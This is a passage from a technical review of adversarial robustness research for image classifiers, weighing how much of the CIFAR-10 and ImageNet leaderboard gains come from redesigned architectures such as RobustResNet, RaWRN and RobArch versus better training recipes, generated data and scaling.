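WRN-34-R, which widens the first two stages and narrows the last, has 68.1 million parameters, close to the 66.5 million in WRN-34-12, the baseline Huang, Wang and colleagues chose for it. But it uses 19.1 billion FLOPs, about twice the baseline's 9.6 billion. By a hand count, the first two stages account for 92% of WRN-34-R's computation because their feature maps are large.

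In the three-run comparison by Huang, Lu and colleagues, WRN-34-R beat WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points. Comparing WRN-34-R with WRN-46-14, a plain network with similar computation, tests whether the gain remains when computation is matched.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 52.63% | 26.28% |
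| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9 million | 19.9 billion | 55.84% | 28.48% |

At equal computation, WRN-34-R's advantage falls to 0.60 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on CIFAR-100. It still has about half as many parameters as WRN-46-14, so its main advantage is its smaller size. In the original comparison, WRN-34-R used twice the computation of its rival. With the best saved version of each network, Huang, Wang and colleagues found gains under AutoAttack of 0.85 points with ordinary adversarial training, 1.63 with TRADES and 1.27 with MART.

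This weakness comes mostly from scaling the network up, not from narrowing the last stage. The unscaled 10-10-4 network needs less computation than WRN-34-10. Doubling all its widths to make WRN-34-R quadrupled the computation and added another 0.36 points. Huang, Wang and colleagues had decided against combinations of depth and width partly because those combinations needed more computation, but WRN-34-R needs almost three times as much as WRN-34-10.

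A3 is the closest match to WRN-34-R in parameters and FLOPs together. It has 11% more parameters and 4% more FLOPs, and is 2.61 points more robust on CIFAR-10 and 2.17 points more robust on CIFAR-100. Huang, Lu and colleagues report that even a network with ordinary basic blocks, built with the A1 depths and widths, was about as robust as WRN-34-R with 3.8 times fewer parameters and FLOPs.

### Did the plain networks get a fair recipe?

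All the TRADES comparisons above kept the usual penalty weight of 6, although Wu and colleagues had found that wider networks need a larger one. To explain why, they derived a bound on the loss's sensitivity to the input for very wide, fully connected networks, and this bound grows with the square root of width times depth. They provided better evidence by measuring convolutional networks during training, where the largest input gradients were generally higher in wider networks.

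However, the accuracy lost to a poorly tuned penalty depends on the attack. The table below gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under four attacks. FAB and Square are components of AutoAttack.

| Attack | WRN-34-5, weight 6 | WRN-34-10, weight 6 | WRN-34-10, weight 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 54.50% | 54.23% | 56.29% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 53.14% | 54.02% | 54.57% |
| FAB | 52.13% | 52.68% | 54.06% |
| Square | 56.79% | 57.64% | 58.04% |

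At the usual weight, the narrower network was better under PGD-20, but the wider one was better by 0.55 to 0.88 points under the other three attacks. Retuning the wider network added 2.06 points under PGD-20 but only 0.40 to 1.38 under the others. Architecture searches that rank networks by PGD accuracy alone may therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of width.

To avoid a separate search for every width, Wu and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), which changes the penalty weight λ during training:

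$$\lambda_t = \max\!\left(\lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\left(\zeta - \frac{\ell_{\text{nat}}}{\ell_{\text{rob}}}\right),\,0\right)$$

Here ℓ_nat is the loss on clean images, ℓ_rob is the extra loss under attack, and α is a small step size. The target ratio ζ comes from a thin network whose penalty weight the researchers have already tuned. If the extra loss grows too large, the ratio drops below ζ and the penalty increases. For WRN-34-10, the weight settled at 16.43, and accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.46%, about the same as with manual tuning (56.43%). The method took 50 GPU-hours, including tuning the thin network, compared with 192 for manual tuning.

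A WRN-34-10 trained with WAR reached 54.73% under AutoAttack, slightly above A1's 54.42%. The earlier TRADES entry for the same plain architecture scored 53.08%, higher than the 52.80% that Huang, Lu and colleagues obtained for the much larger WRN-70-16. These numbers come from different groups with different learning-rate schedules, so they can't be used to rank the architectures, but they show that the plain networks in the matched comparison were not close to their best. A1 might also improve with a retuned penalty, so the three-point gain holds only for the shared recipe.

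That recipe may also explain why increasing size helped so little. When Wu and colleagues used WAR with extra unlabelled images, doubling the width of WRN-28-10, which roughly quadruples its parameters, raised its AutoAttack accuracy by 1.82 points, from 60.02% to 61.84%. The plain networks above gained less from a sevenfold increase in parameters.

### Larger networks help more on ImageNet

Earlier work had encouraged researchers to build larger robust networks. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) found that adding layers beyond ResNet-152 barely improved ordinary ImageNet classification but kept improving robustness, up to a network with 638 layers. According to Huang, Lu and colleagues, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) also found that deeper models did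 better.

Xie and Yuille used an attack designed to make the network choose one particular wrong class, picked at random. This is harder than causing just any error, which helps explain how their ResNet-152 reached 39.2% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the usual limit on ImageNet. Extra size helped under this attack, but the deeper networks also had more parameters and needed more computation, so the result doesn't show that depth is the best use of either.

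Peng and colleagues' Fast-AT results also suggest that model size matters more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 multiplied the parameters by 2.3 and raised accuracy under ten-step PGD by 5.42 points. Extra capacity is likely more useful on ImageNet because it has many more training images and classes. Adding depth also helped more than adding width. ResNet-152 was 1.75 points more robust than WideResNet50-2, a wider ResNet-50 that has slightly more parameters than ResNet-152 and uses about the same FLOPs.

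### RobArch against ResNet and RegNet

The next table adds FLOPs to some of these Fast-AT results. The FLOPs for the ResNets, WideResNets and RobArch models were counted by hand from the layer widths. RegNet is a family of residual networks for ordinary image classification. The number in each RegNet model's name is its approximate FLOPs in billions. RegNetY adds squeeze-and-excitation modules to the otherwise similar RegNetX.

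| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 4.1 billion | 30.43% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 7.8 billion | 33.90% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 11.5 billion | 35.85% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 69 million | 11.4 billion | 34.10% |
| WideResNet101-2 | 127 million | 22.8 billion | 36.23% |
| RegNetY-3.2GF | 19 million | 3.2 billion | 34.82% |
| RegNetY-8GF | 39 million | 8 billion | 40.15% |
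| RobArch-S | 26 million | 6.2 billion | 39.88% |
| RobArch-M | 46 million | 11.2 billion | 42.06% |
| RobArch-L | 104 million | 25.5 billion | 43.81% |

RobArch-S needs about 50% more computation than ResNet-50, which could explain part of its 9.45-point advantage, but not most of it, because RobArch-S is also 5.98 points more robust than ResNet-101, which has more parameters and needs more computation. At nearly equal FLOPs, RobArch-M beats ResNet-152 by 6.21 points with fewer parameters. When trained with Standard-AT, RobArch-S also beats WideResNet50-2 under AutoAttack, by 44.14% to 38.14%, with little more than half the computation. The advantage over ResNets therefore does not depend on the single-step training method or on how one measures size.

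RobArch-S's estimated lead over RegNetY at equal size or computation is much smaller than its 9.45-point lead over ResNet-50. RegNetY-8GF is slightly more robust than RobArch-S, but it has 50% more parameters and needs about 30% more computation. A straight line between the two RegNetY results, with parameters or FLOPs on a logarithmic scale, gives about 37.2% accuracy at RobArch-S's 26 million parameters and 38.7% at its 6.2 billion FLOPs. This puts RobArch-S about 2.7 points ahead at equal parameters and 1.2 points ahead at equal computation. These estimates are rough because they are based on only two RegNetY networks.

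The estimate for RobArch-M is similar. The model is 1.91 points more robust than RegNetY-8GF, but has 18% more parameters and uses about 40% more computation. The medium RobArch model is 2.18 points more robust than the small one. At that rate, the additional computation would account for about 1.2 points of the lead over RegNetY-8GF, leaving less than one point.

This is not surprising, because RobArch uses many of RegNet's parts. Peng and colleagues credit RegNet with the pattern of stage depths, the later downsampling, and the position and reduction ratio of the squeeze-and-excitation modules. The main difference that clearly improved robustness is the activation function, SiLU instead of ReLU, which added 2.87 points. Before that change, the network that became RobArch-S had reached 36.61%, slightly below the estimate for a RegNetY with the same number of parameters and two points below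 the estimate at equal FLOPs.

Peng and colleagues compared RobArch only with the standard RegNetY, although SiLU would be easy to use in RegNetY too. They also trained the RegNets only with Fast-AT, which suits some architectures much better than others. ShuffleNet V2, for example, reached 49.99% clean accuracy but only 0.01% under the attack. RegNetY did not collapse in this way, but multi-step training could still change the gap between it and RobArch. On this evidence, RobArch's main contributions were showing that an existing design for ordinary classification also works well in adversarial training, and adding a smooth activation.

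## On CIFAR-10, how much of the leaderboard gain belongs to the training recipe?

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the training recipe. Better training raised the accuracy of a plain WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack from 51.66% to 62.80%, a gain of 11.14 percentage points. Replacing that network with RobustResNet-A1 added 2.76 points with the weakest recipe and 0.90 with the strongest. All accuracies below are for AutoAttack unless stated otherwise.

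Training alone had already produced large differences in score among early leaderboard entries. In a version of RobustBench whose newest entries date from November 2020, the 21 highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models were all wide residual networks. Several groups had trained the same WRN-34-10 without extra data. The original multi-step adversarial training reached 44.04%. Adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, reached 56.17%, which is 12.13 points higher with the same architecture and training images.

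### Separating the recipe from the architecture

Huang, Lu and colleagues tested their RobustResNets under three recipes. The baseline is the 100-pass TRADES training from their search. The second trains for 400 passes, averages the network's weights over the course of training, and adds CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another. The third, used for A1's leaderboard entry, includes 500,000 extra unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection.

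| Recipe | Plain network | RobustResNet | Gain (pp) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline TRADES | WRN-28-10: 51.66% | A1: 54.42% | 2.76 | 5.7% |
| Longer training, weight averaging, CutMix | WRN-28-10: 57.50% | A1: 59.39% | 1.89 | 4.4% |
| 500,000 extra images | WRN-28-10: 62.80% | A1: 63.70% | 0.90 | 2.4% |
| Baseline TRADES | WRN-70-16: 52.80% | A4: 56.29% | 3.49 | 7.4% |
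| Longer training, weight averaging, CutMix | WRN-70-16: 60.07% | A4: 61.10% | 1.03 | 2.6% |

The last column gives the gain as a share of the plain network's errors. This share falls by more than half for both pairs, so the gain in points can't be shrinking only because a better recipe leaves fewer errors to remove.

From a WRN-28-10 with the baseline recipe to A1 with extra images, accuracy rises by 12.04 points. The architecture's part of that rise depends on which change comes first:

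| Comparison | Total gain (pp) | Architecture's part if it changes first | Architecture's part if it changes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 to A1, with extra images | 12.04 | 2.76 (23%) | 0.90 (7%) |
| WRN-70-16 to A4, without extra images | 8.30 | 3.49 (42%) | 1.03 (12%) |

The last two columns differ because a better recipe and a better architecture correct some of the same errors. The last column is more useful for explaining a leaderboard rank, because anyone can apply the stronger recipe to a plain network too.

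These shares are approximate, because the group trained both networks only in the baseline comparisons. For the stronger recipes, it took the plain networks' scores from other groups, whose training differed in its details. Four groups trained a WRN-28-10 with the same 500,000 extra images, and their models scored 59.53%, 60.04%, 62.50% and 62.80%. That spread of 3.27 points is larger than A1's advantage under any of the three recipes. If one group trained both networks with the strongest recipe, A1's gain could be well above or below 0.90 points.

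The stronger recipes probably include an architectural change as well. The baseline networks used ReLU, but Huang, Lu and colleagues cite Rebuffi and colleagues, who produced the plain scores of 57.50% and 60.07%, among those who used SiLU. Part of what looks like a recipe gain may therefore come from the activation function. Huang's group also found SiLU better than ReLU under its longer recipe, although most of its baseline results had favoured ReLU. An ablation that uses little training compute can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong component for a network that will later be trained with more.

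Huang, Lu and colleagues argue that architecture can affect robustness as much as the training method does. That is plausible when the training methods being compared are different losses on the same 50,000 images, but longer training and extra data change accuracy by much more.

Increasing the size of the WRNs also helped more under the longer recipe. Moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 2.57 points under that recipe, compared with 1.14 under the baseline, while moving from A1 to A4 added about the same under both (1.71 and 1.87). This helps explain why the gap between the large networks closed so quickly.

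The new design kept a clearer advantage in size. Under the longer recipe, A2 scored 60.00%, almost the same as WRN-70-16's 60.07%, with 39 million parameters instead of 267 million and little more than a quarter of the computation. A4 has 147 million parameters and uses 39.4 billion FLOPs, according to the study's tables. The study's text mistakenly gives A4's parameter count as 39.4 million, although the same sentence correctly gives the reduction from WRN-70-16 as 120 million parameters.

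### How generated images enter training

The largest later gains came from images that a computer had generated. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used one called the elucidating diffusion model (EDM). For CIFAR-10, its training required no outside photographs. Their procedure for one million generated images has four steps:

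1. The diffusion model generates five million images. The researchers choose the class of each image in advance, and that class becomes its label.
2. An ordinary WRN-28-10 classifier scores the images, and the researchers keep the top 20% in each class.
3. Each training batch combines 30% original images with 70% generated ones.
4. PGD perturbs the images in the batch, and the network trains on them with TRADES.

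For more than one million generated images, the researchers skip the selection and reduce the original images to 20% of each batch. One pass is still 50,000 images, so adding generated images doesn't by itself make training longer, but it changes how often the network trains on each image. In 400 passes with one million generated images, the network trains on each original image about 120 times instead of 400, and on each generated image about 14 times. In the largest run, with 50 million generated images and 2,000 passes, it trains on each generated image 1.6 times on average.

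Less repetition helps to prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Wang and colleagues measured this with a WRN-28-10 and 400 passes:

| Generated images | Accuracy of the best saved version | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
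| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network performed best after only 91 passes through the data and then got worse. This late decline disappeared with half a million or more generated images.

Increasing the set of generated images from one million to 50 million added only about one point, because 400 passes were too few to benefit from the larger set. In a separate test with 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, extending it from 400 to 800 passes lowered the best score from 54.57% to 53.13%. Part of the gain from generated data therefore comes from extra training that would not have helped with the original images alone.

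Image quality also affects accuracy. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. With five denoising steps, EDM's images had an FID of 35.54, and the classifier trained with them reached 57.78% accuracy. With 20 steps, the FID fell to 1.82 and accuracy rose to 63.35%.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on one million images from an older diffusion model and reached 60.73%. Wang and colleagues reached 63.96% with one million images from EDM, a newer diffusion model, using the same network, number of passes and batch size. They also labelled their images differently and left out CutMix, so image quality may not explain all of the 3.23-point difference. Still, changing the training data gained more than replacing WRN-28-10 with A1 did under any recipe.

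Other parts of the recipe also mattered less with generated images. Adding CutMix lowered accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, and varying the TRADES penalty weight between 4 and 8 changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points. Wu and colleagues found that wide networks were at a disadvantage when this weight was fixed. That disadvantage may matter less with generated data, but Wang's group varied the weight only on WRN-28-10.

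### RaWRN against a stronger baseline

Peng and colleagues compared plain and redesigned wide networks under several recipes, including the one from Wang's group. Each redesigned network has roughly the same number of parameters as its plain counterpart, 37 million in the smaller pair and 267 million in the larger.

| Recipe | WRN-28-10 | RaWRN-28-10 | Gain (pp) | WRN-70-16 | RaWRN-70-16 | Gain (pp) |
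|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 | – | – | – |
| MART | 50.30% | 50.81% | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| 1 million generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| 50 million generated images | – | – | – | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

Peng and colleagues describe the improvement as one to three points, but three of these seven gains are about half a point or less. For the larger network, the gain shrinks steadily as the training recipe improves. Accuracy rises by 20.88 points from a plain WRN-70-16 with standard adversarial training to RaWRN-70-16 with 50 million generated images. Changing the architecture accounts for 1.94 of those points (9%) if that change is made first and 0.38 (2%) if it is made last.

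The smaller network doesn't follow this pattern. Its gain is 0.31 points with TRADES, but 3.45 with the recipe that uses both TRADES and generated images. The redesigned network may benefit more from a larger training set.

A weak baseline could also explain part of the gain. Wang's group had trained the plain WRN-28-10 five times on one million generated images and averaged 63.35%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Peng's group used the same batch size and number of passes but reached only 61.66%. For WRN-70-16, Wang's group reported 65.54% and Peng's group 65.02%. Measured against Wang's scores, the gains from the redesign fall to 1.76 points for WRN-28-10 and 0.79 points for WRN-70-16.

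Those lower figures could understate the redesign's gains, because whatever reduced the plain networks' accuracy in Peng's experiments may have affected the redesigned networks as well. The smaller network's gain is therefore probably between 1.76 and 3.45 points.

The comparison with 50 million generated images has the same problem. The plain network's clean and robust accuracies exactly match those Wang and colleagues published, so the two networks were almost certainly trained by different groups. If Peng's setup again lowered accuracy by about half a point, the advantage of RaWRN-70-16 would be closer to 0.9 points than 0.38. That would still be small compared with the 5.15 points that the plain WRN-70-16 gained in Wang's experiments when the generated set grew from one million to 50 million images and training was longer.

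Another reason for the small gain is that Wang's plain networks already use SiLU, one of the changes in the Ra design, so the 0.38-point lead under AutoAttack measures only what the remaining changes add. The lead was larger under PGD-20, where RaWRN-70-16 was 1.39 points ahead, while clean accuracy was almost identical (93.27% vs. 93.25%).

As with the RobustResNets, the design reduces model size more than it improves accuracy. RaWRN-28-10 has about a seventh of the parameters of a plain WRN-70-16. With one million generated images, it scored 65.11%, about the same as the WRN-70-16 in Peng's experiments and 0.43 points below the one in Wang's.

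The RobustResNet design may be better than RaWRN's under the baseline recipe. With TRADES, A1 scored 54.42% and RaWRN-28-10 scored 52.10%, although A1 has about half as many parameters. The two groups trained their models separately, but their plain WRN-28-10s scored 51.66% and 51.79%, so their recipes seem to have been about equally effective.

### Scaling laws for plain wide networks

The next record came from a better division of computation between network size and data. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as these. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight plain wide networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters. They used up to 100 million generated images at several levels of quality, and one of their formulas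 has the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on the test set, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Image quality affects the last two terms. Written in terms of FID, the group's definitions are

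$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon},\qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$$

This lets the formula account separately for two effects of poor images. They can make additional data less useful, and they can raise the loss that remains no matter how much data is added.

For plain wide networks, ten-step adversarial training takes about C = 7822 × N × D operations. To find the best network for a fixed budget C, one can replace D with C/(7822N) and set the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero. This gives

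$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N^{*}\propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\quad D^{*}\propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With this formula, the fitted exponents were 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for data, so when the budget quadruples, the network size and the number of images should each roughly double. With the worst images, a simpler fitting method gave an exponent of 0.73 for size, which means that more of the budget should go to the network when the data are poor.

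By these estimates, the WRN-70-16 from Wang's group was too large for its training set. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, the 79-million-parameter WRN-82-8, on more images with the same training budget. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for WRN-70-16. It also beat RaWRN-70-16, which scored 71.07% and has more than three times as many parameters. With a larger budget, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples reached 73.71%.

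However, WRN-82-8 is deeper and narrower than WRN-70-16 as well as smaller, with 13 blocks per stage instead of 11 and half the widening factor. By a hand count, its depth share is 0.62, against 0.41 for WRN-70-16 and the 0.7 that RobustScaling recommends. Its width-depth ratio is about 15, against 35 for WRN-70-16 and a recommended maximum of 13.5 in *Robust Principles*. WRN-82-8 is therefore much closer to both architectural rules, although its stages are still uniform. Bartoldson's group did not separate the effect of shape from the effects of size, data quantity and slightly better generated images, so some of the 0.90-point gain may come from architecture.

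The group knew the Ra design had improved the earlier record, but chose the plain network because so much work on this problem already uses it. The plain network's success doesn't show that plain networks are better than RaWRNs, since the group never trained a RaWRN with the improved recipe.

The scaling law would also need new measurements for the redesigned families. Its constant, 7822, reflects how many operations a plain wide network performs per parameter. By a hand count, A1 performs almost twice as many as WRN-28-10, so training it on the same number of images takes almost twice as much compute per parameter. The law's exponents could differ too.

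The formula predicts that scaling alone can raise accuracy only to about 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. To see why, three members of the group classified the 2,629 attacked images that WRN-94-16 got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The group judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their original labels, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else.

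Three participants from the research team are too few for a precise estimate of human accuracy. But if models cannot get about a tenth of the test right, the share of errors that A1 removes should be calculated from a ceiling of 90% accuracy, not 100%. That share would still fall, from 7.2% under the baseline recipe to 5.8% with longer training and 3.3% with extra images.

The scaling results also give a reason to keep working on architecture. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy by scaling would require about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for training WRN-94-16. They conclude that progress will require better architectures and more efficient training algorithms.

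### The CIFAR-10 record after RaWRN

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, improved the record without training a new network. They started from a model with 73.71% accuracy, the same score as WRN-94-16, and raised it to 75.28%. Their method first measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over the training set. It then inserts the following operation before every activation function:

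$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Values close to the channel's average are set to that average, while values further away stay unchanged. The idea is that these small, common variations contribute little to classification, but an attacker can exploit them. α is chosen by searching for the value that gives the most robustness while preserving clean accuracy.

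The gain of 1.57 points is about four times the gain of RaWRN-70-16 over its plain counterpart with 50 million images. However, the 1.57 points may partly reflect a weakened attack. No gradient passes through the flat part of the operation, which is why Amini and colleagues add the operation after training. The missing gradients could also hinder three of AutoAttack's four attacks, which rely on gradients.

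The table follows the highest scores for models that train on no photographs beyond CIFAR-10.

| Date | Network | Accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | Larger network and improved training |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 66.11% | 100 million generated images |
| February 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 50 million better generated images |
| August 2023 | RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | Redesigned architecture |
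| April 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | Larger network and 500 million training samples |
| June 2024 | Apparently WRN-94-16 | 75.28% | MeanSparse applied after training |

The record rose by 18.14 points in less than four years, of which the redesigned architecture contributed 0.38 in August 2023. The next record used a plain network again. One likely reason is that very large training runs are expensive, and a group that can afford only one has little incentive to change the architecture when the existing recipes, pretrained models and published comparisons all use plain wide networks.

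The 75.28% score dates from June 2024, so it doesn't show which model leads in 2026. In more recent work on the training recipe, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal, in addition to generated images. Aligning classifiers with these representations consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets and settings in that study.

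## On ImageNet, do the gains survive better-trained rivals?

RobArch kept almost all of its lead over ResNet-50 when both were trained with multi-step methods instead of Fast-AT. Its lead over other kinds of network disappeared in 2023, when other groups found much better ways to train them. Unless stated otherwise, the accuracies below are for ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

### Fast-AT against Standard-AT

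Peng and colleagues chose every component of RobArch using Fast-AT, which takes less compute, but trained the finished models with Standard-AT. They copied the Standard-AT settings from an earlier study of ResNet-50, with about 100 passes over the training images and a three-step attack. To check whether Fast-AT had led them to poor choices, they also used Standard-AT to train a randomly chosen intermediate network from the roadmap, which has all the features of RobArch-S except SiLU and the removal of a normalisation layer.

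| Network | Fast-AT, PGD-10 | Standard-AT, PGD-10 | Gain from the recipe (pp) | Standard-AT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43% | 39.66% | 9.23 | 34.96% |
| Intermediate network | 36.61% | 45.67% | 9.06 | 41.44% |
| RobArch-S | 39.88% | 48.19% | 8.31 | 44.14% |
| Lead of RobArch-S over ResNet-50 (pp) | 9.45 | 8.53 | – | 9.18 |

Training ResNet-50 with Standard-AT instead of Fast-AT adds 9.23 points, and replacing it with RobArch-S under Fast-AT adds 9.45. Making both changes adds 17.76 points. The architecture accounts for 53% of that gain if it changes first and 48% if it changes last, whereas on CIFAR-10 its share fell to between 2% and 12% when it changed last. RobArch-S also removes about the same share of ResNet-50's errors under both recipes, 13.6% with Fast-AT and 14.1% with Standard-AT. Its gain in points is slightly smaller with Standard-AT, mostly because the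 last two steps of the roadmap together add 2.52 points instead of 3.27.

Fast-AT also ranked these networks correctly. Peng's group gives results under both recipes for seven networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WideResNet50-2, the intermediate network and the three RobArch models), and they rank in the same order under each. But all seven are close relatives of ResNet-50.

The architecture adds less for larger networks, but the gains are still large. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies of 39.78% for ResNet-101 and 42.00% for WideResNet101-2. RobArch-M beats ResNet-101 by 6.48 points, and RobArch-L beats WideResNet101-2 by 6.94 points. As with Fast-AT, extra computation can't explain these gains, since even the smaller RobArch-S beats ResNet-101 by 4.36 points.

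Standard-AT is a better recipe than Fast-AT but not strong by later standards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gains would hold under the recipes other groups published soon afterwards.

### RobArch against XCiT

In January 2023, Peng's group claimed the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet, ahead of the XCiT transformers that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained. Transformers use an operation called attention to combine information across image patches. XCiT also borrows some elements from convolutional networks.

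Peng's group matched the two families' parameter counts but not their computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) gives FLOPs for most of these models. The value for RobArch-M was counted by hand.

| Parameters | XCiT, FLOPs | XCiT, AutoAttack | RobArch, FLOPs | RobArch, AutoAttack | Lead of RobArch (pp) | Estimated lead at equal FLOPs (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
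| 26 million | 4.8 billion | 41.78% | 6.3 billion | 44.14% | 2.36 | 0.7 |
| 46 million | 8.5 billion | 45.24% | 11.2 billion | 46.26% | 1.02 | 0.2 |
| 104 million | 19.0 billion | 47.60% | 25.7 billion | 48.94% | 1.34 | 0.5 |

The estimates in the last column assume that XCiT's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of its FLOPs. The last estimate is the least certain because it extends the line beyond the largest XCiT. All three are within the margin of error, since each AutoAttack score is based on 5,000 images and has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The XCiTs were also more accurate on clean images, by about 2.2 points at the two smaller sizes and 0.3 at the largest.

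The training recipes also differed. Debenedetti's group trained the XCiTs for 110 epochs (passes over the training images) with a one-step attack, while the RobArch models had 100 or 110 epochs with a three-step attack. Singh and colleagues approximate the computation needed for adversarial training by multiplying the number of epochs by one more than the number of attack steps. The result is how many times the network processes each training image, which is 220 for the XCiTs and 400 to 440 for RobArch. Including RobArch's higher FLOPs, its training took about two and a half times as much computation.

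The additional attack steps alone could account for RobArch's lead at two of the three sizes. When Singh and colleagues trained one of their own networks, going from one step to two added 1.1 points, and going from two to three added 0.7 in a longer run. Together these gains come to 1.8 points, which is more than the lead at those two sizes. However, that network was not an XCiT, so the same steps might help XCiT more or less.

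Debenedetti's group trained an even closer rival, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. It is the smallest version of ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet that takes several features from the Swin transformer. ConvNeXt-T reached 44.40% with the same number of epochs and attack steps as the XCiTs, while RobArch-S scored 44.12% when Singh's group retested it. ConvNeXt-T has 10% more parameters than RobArch-S but needs almost 30% less computation per image, and it had half as many training passes. RobArch-S was therefore probably not the more efficient design even before training recipes improved.

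### When the exploratory recipe fails

Fast-AT gave very different results for ConvNeXt-T. In Peng's experiments, ConvNeXt-T reached only 10.51% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 18.49% for Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, and 30.43% for ResNet-50. A researcher who relied on this recipe would have rejected both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T.

Clean accuracy was low too, so these failures are not catastrophic overfitting. ConvNeXt-T had mostly failed to learn the classification task. It classified only 21.35% of clean images correctly, and about half of those stayed correct under attack, not far below the 54% for ResNet-50. Peng and colleagues suggest that the optimiser and learning rate were unsuitable, since networks of this kind usually need very small learning rates and AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

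Later results support that explanation. Singh's group trained ConvNeXt-T from random weights with AdamW and a two-step attack. After 50 epochs, it reached 37.1% under AutoAttack, a harder test than ten-step PGD. But they also trained for longer than Fast-AT does and used a stronger attack during training, so the optimiser may not be the only cause.

Catastrophic overfitting ruined the ResNet-50s with smaller stem kernels, and robust accuracy was only 0.55% with a 3×3 kernel. But small kernels can work well in a stem. Singh's group gave ConvNeXt-T a stem with two convolutions, each halving the resolution, and varied the size of the first kernel. With multi-step training, robust accuracy was 47.6% for a 7×7 kernel, 47.4% for 5×5 and 46.2% for 3×3. When they trained the complete networks on clean images first, the difference between 5×5 and 3×3 was negligible, and they chose 3×3 for their final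 design because it needs less computation.

Fast-AT also makes it hard to find the best depth. In Peng's series of progressively deeper and narrower networks, catastrophic overfitting occurred at 54 blocks. Clean accuracy jumped to 61.36%, while robust accuracy fell to 27.23% at a limit of 4/255 and 5.67% at 8/255. But a network with 108 blocks did not collapse, reaching 55.76%, 31.31% and 13.03% on the same three measures. Depth alone doesn't determine when the failure occurs, so the result of following the group's advice to add depth until it happens depends partly on chance.

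A single setting can also make multi-step training fail. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual value reduced the accuracy of Singh's ConvNeXt-T with the new stem from 47.5% to 27.5%. Lowering it to one-tenth of the usual value gave 47.2%.

### A recipe worth more than the architecture

Singh's group improved training in three stages. First, they started from a network that already classified clean ImageNet images well, instead of from random weights. They then added heavy augmentation, which distorts training images, erases parts of them or mixes them together. Finally, they trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. None of these changes required images from outside ImageNet.

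They applied the recipe to ConvNeXt-T and to ViT-S, a small version of the original vision transformer. Both normally have a patchify stem, so they also tried versions with a convolutional stem. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Training recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
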